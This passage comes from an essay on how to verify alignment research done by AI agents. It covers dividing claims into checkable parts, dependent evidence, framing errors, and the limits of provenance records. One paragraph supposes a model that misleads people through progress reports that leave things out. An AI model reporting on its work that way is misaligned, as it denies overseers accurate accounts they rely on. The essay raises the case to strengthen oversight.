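The claim that the new training method makes the model more honest can be divided this way. Someone can check whether the reported rates came from the stated runs, and whether both models were tested with the same prompts and scorer. It is harder to judge whether the scorer uses the right definition of deception and whether the prompts resemble situations in which a lie would matter. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

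They also object that existing methods don't explain how to combine the separate answers. A debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, which is correct if every step is correct. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so if two correct answers rest on the same assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. Engineers who build safety cases for other systems sometimes map these dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each claim depends on others. However, the network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. Using a few key studies would simplify it, but if an agent selects those studies, the conclusion depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter.

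### When the framing is the error

A research programme may also address the wrong question. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using estimates of how likely loans were to default together. Those estimates came from years when American house prices were rising, so even correct calculations could fail once prices fell. Testing them on held-out data from the same years would not have exposed the problem.

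A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives an example from biology. Two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal are about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. In the commenter's view, one experiment rests on a false assumption and measures something else. Carlsmith replies that biologists can probably test this explanation once somebody suggests it. The commenter answers that people can check a gap that an AI system points out, but can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. Litvak's results fit this worry, since all seven planted errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper.

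The deception programme could have a similar gap. Suppose all of its studies measure lies in single answers, but the next model misleads people only over several days of work, by leaving things out of its progress reports. Even if all the studies are correct, the model could still be unsafe.

Agents have so far shown little ability to notice that they need a different approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents never started again with a better design, and both had given up their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours of their six days. Repeating one of the projects with another company's model and software produced nearly all the same failures. Two research questions are too few to support a general rule, but the results are a reason to have people from outside a programme examine its assumptions.

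### What provenance can and cannot reveal

Provenance records help most with the shared-scorer problem. A program that can find every result affected by a corrupted file can also find that all five studies used the same scorer, starting model or version of the research agent. The team can then rescore some of the saved answers with a different scorer, or at least stop counting the five studies as independent evidence.

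Somebody has to test the scorer to estimate the 5% chance that it is faulty, because the records do not contain that figure. The records also leave out unstated assumptions. A team could ask agents to list each study's assumptions in its record, so that a search for one assumption finds every study that relies on it. Such a search would reveal that ten papers depend on the same theory, but only if somebody recognised the theory as an assumption.

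Provenance also can't show whether a team asked the right question or chose the right measure. The published code for the experiment on misleading people recorded exactly where it cut each story. Chandna and colleagues looked there only because their own trained models kept giving the same letter, always A or always B, whatever the question. They then had to ask whether anyone could have answered the questions from the remaining text.
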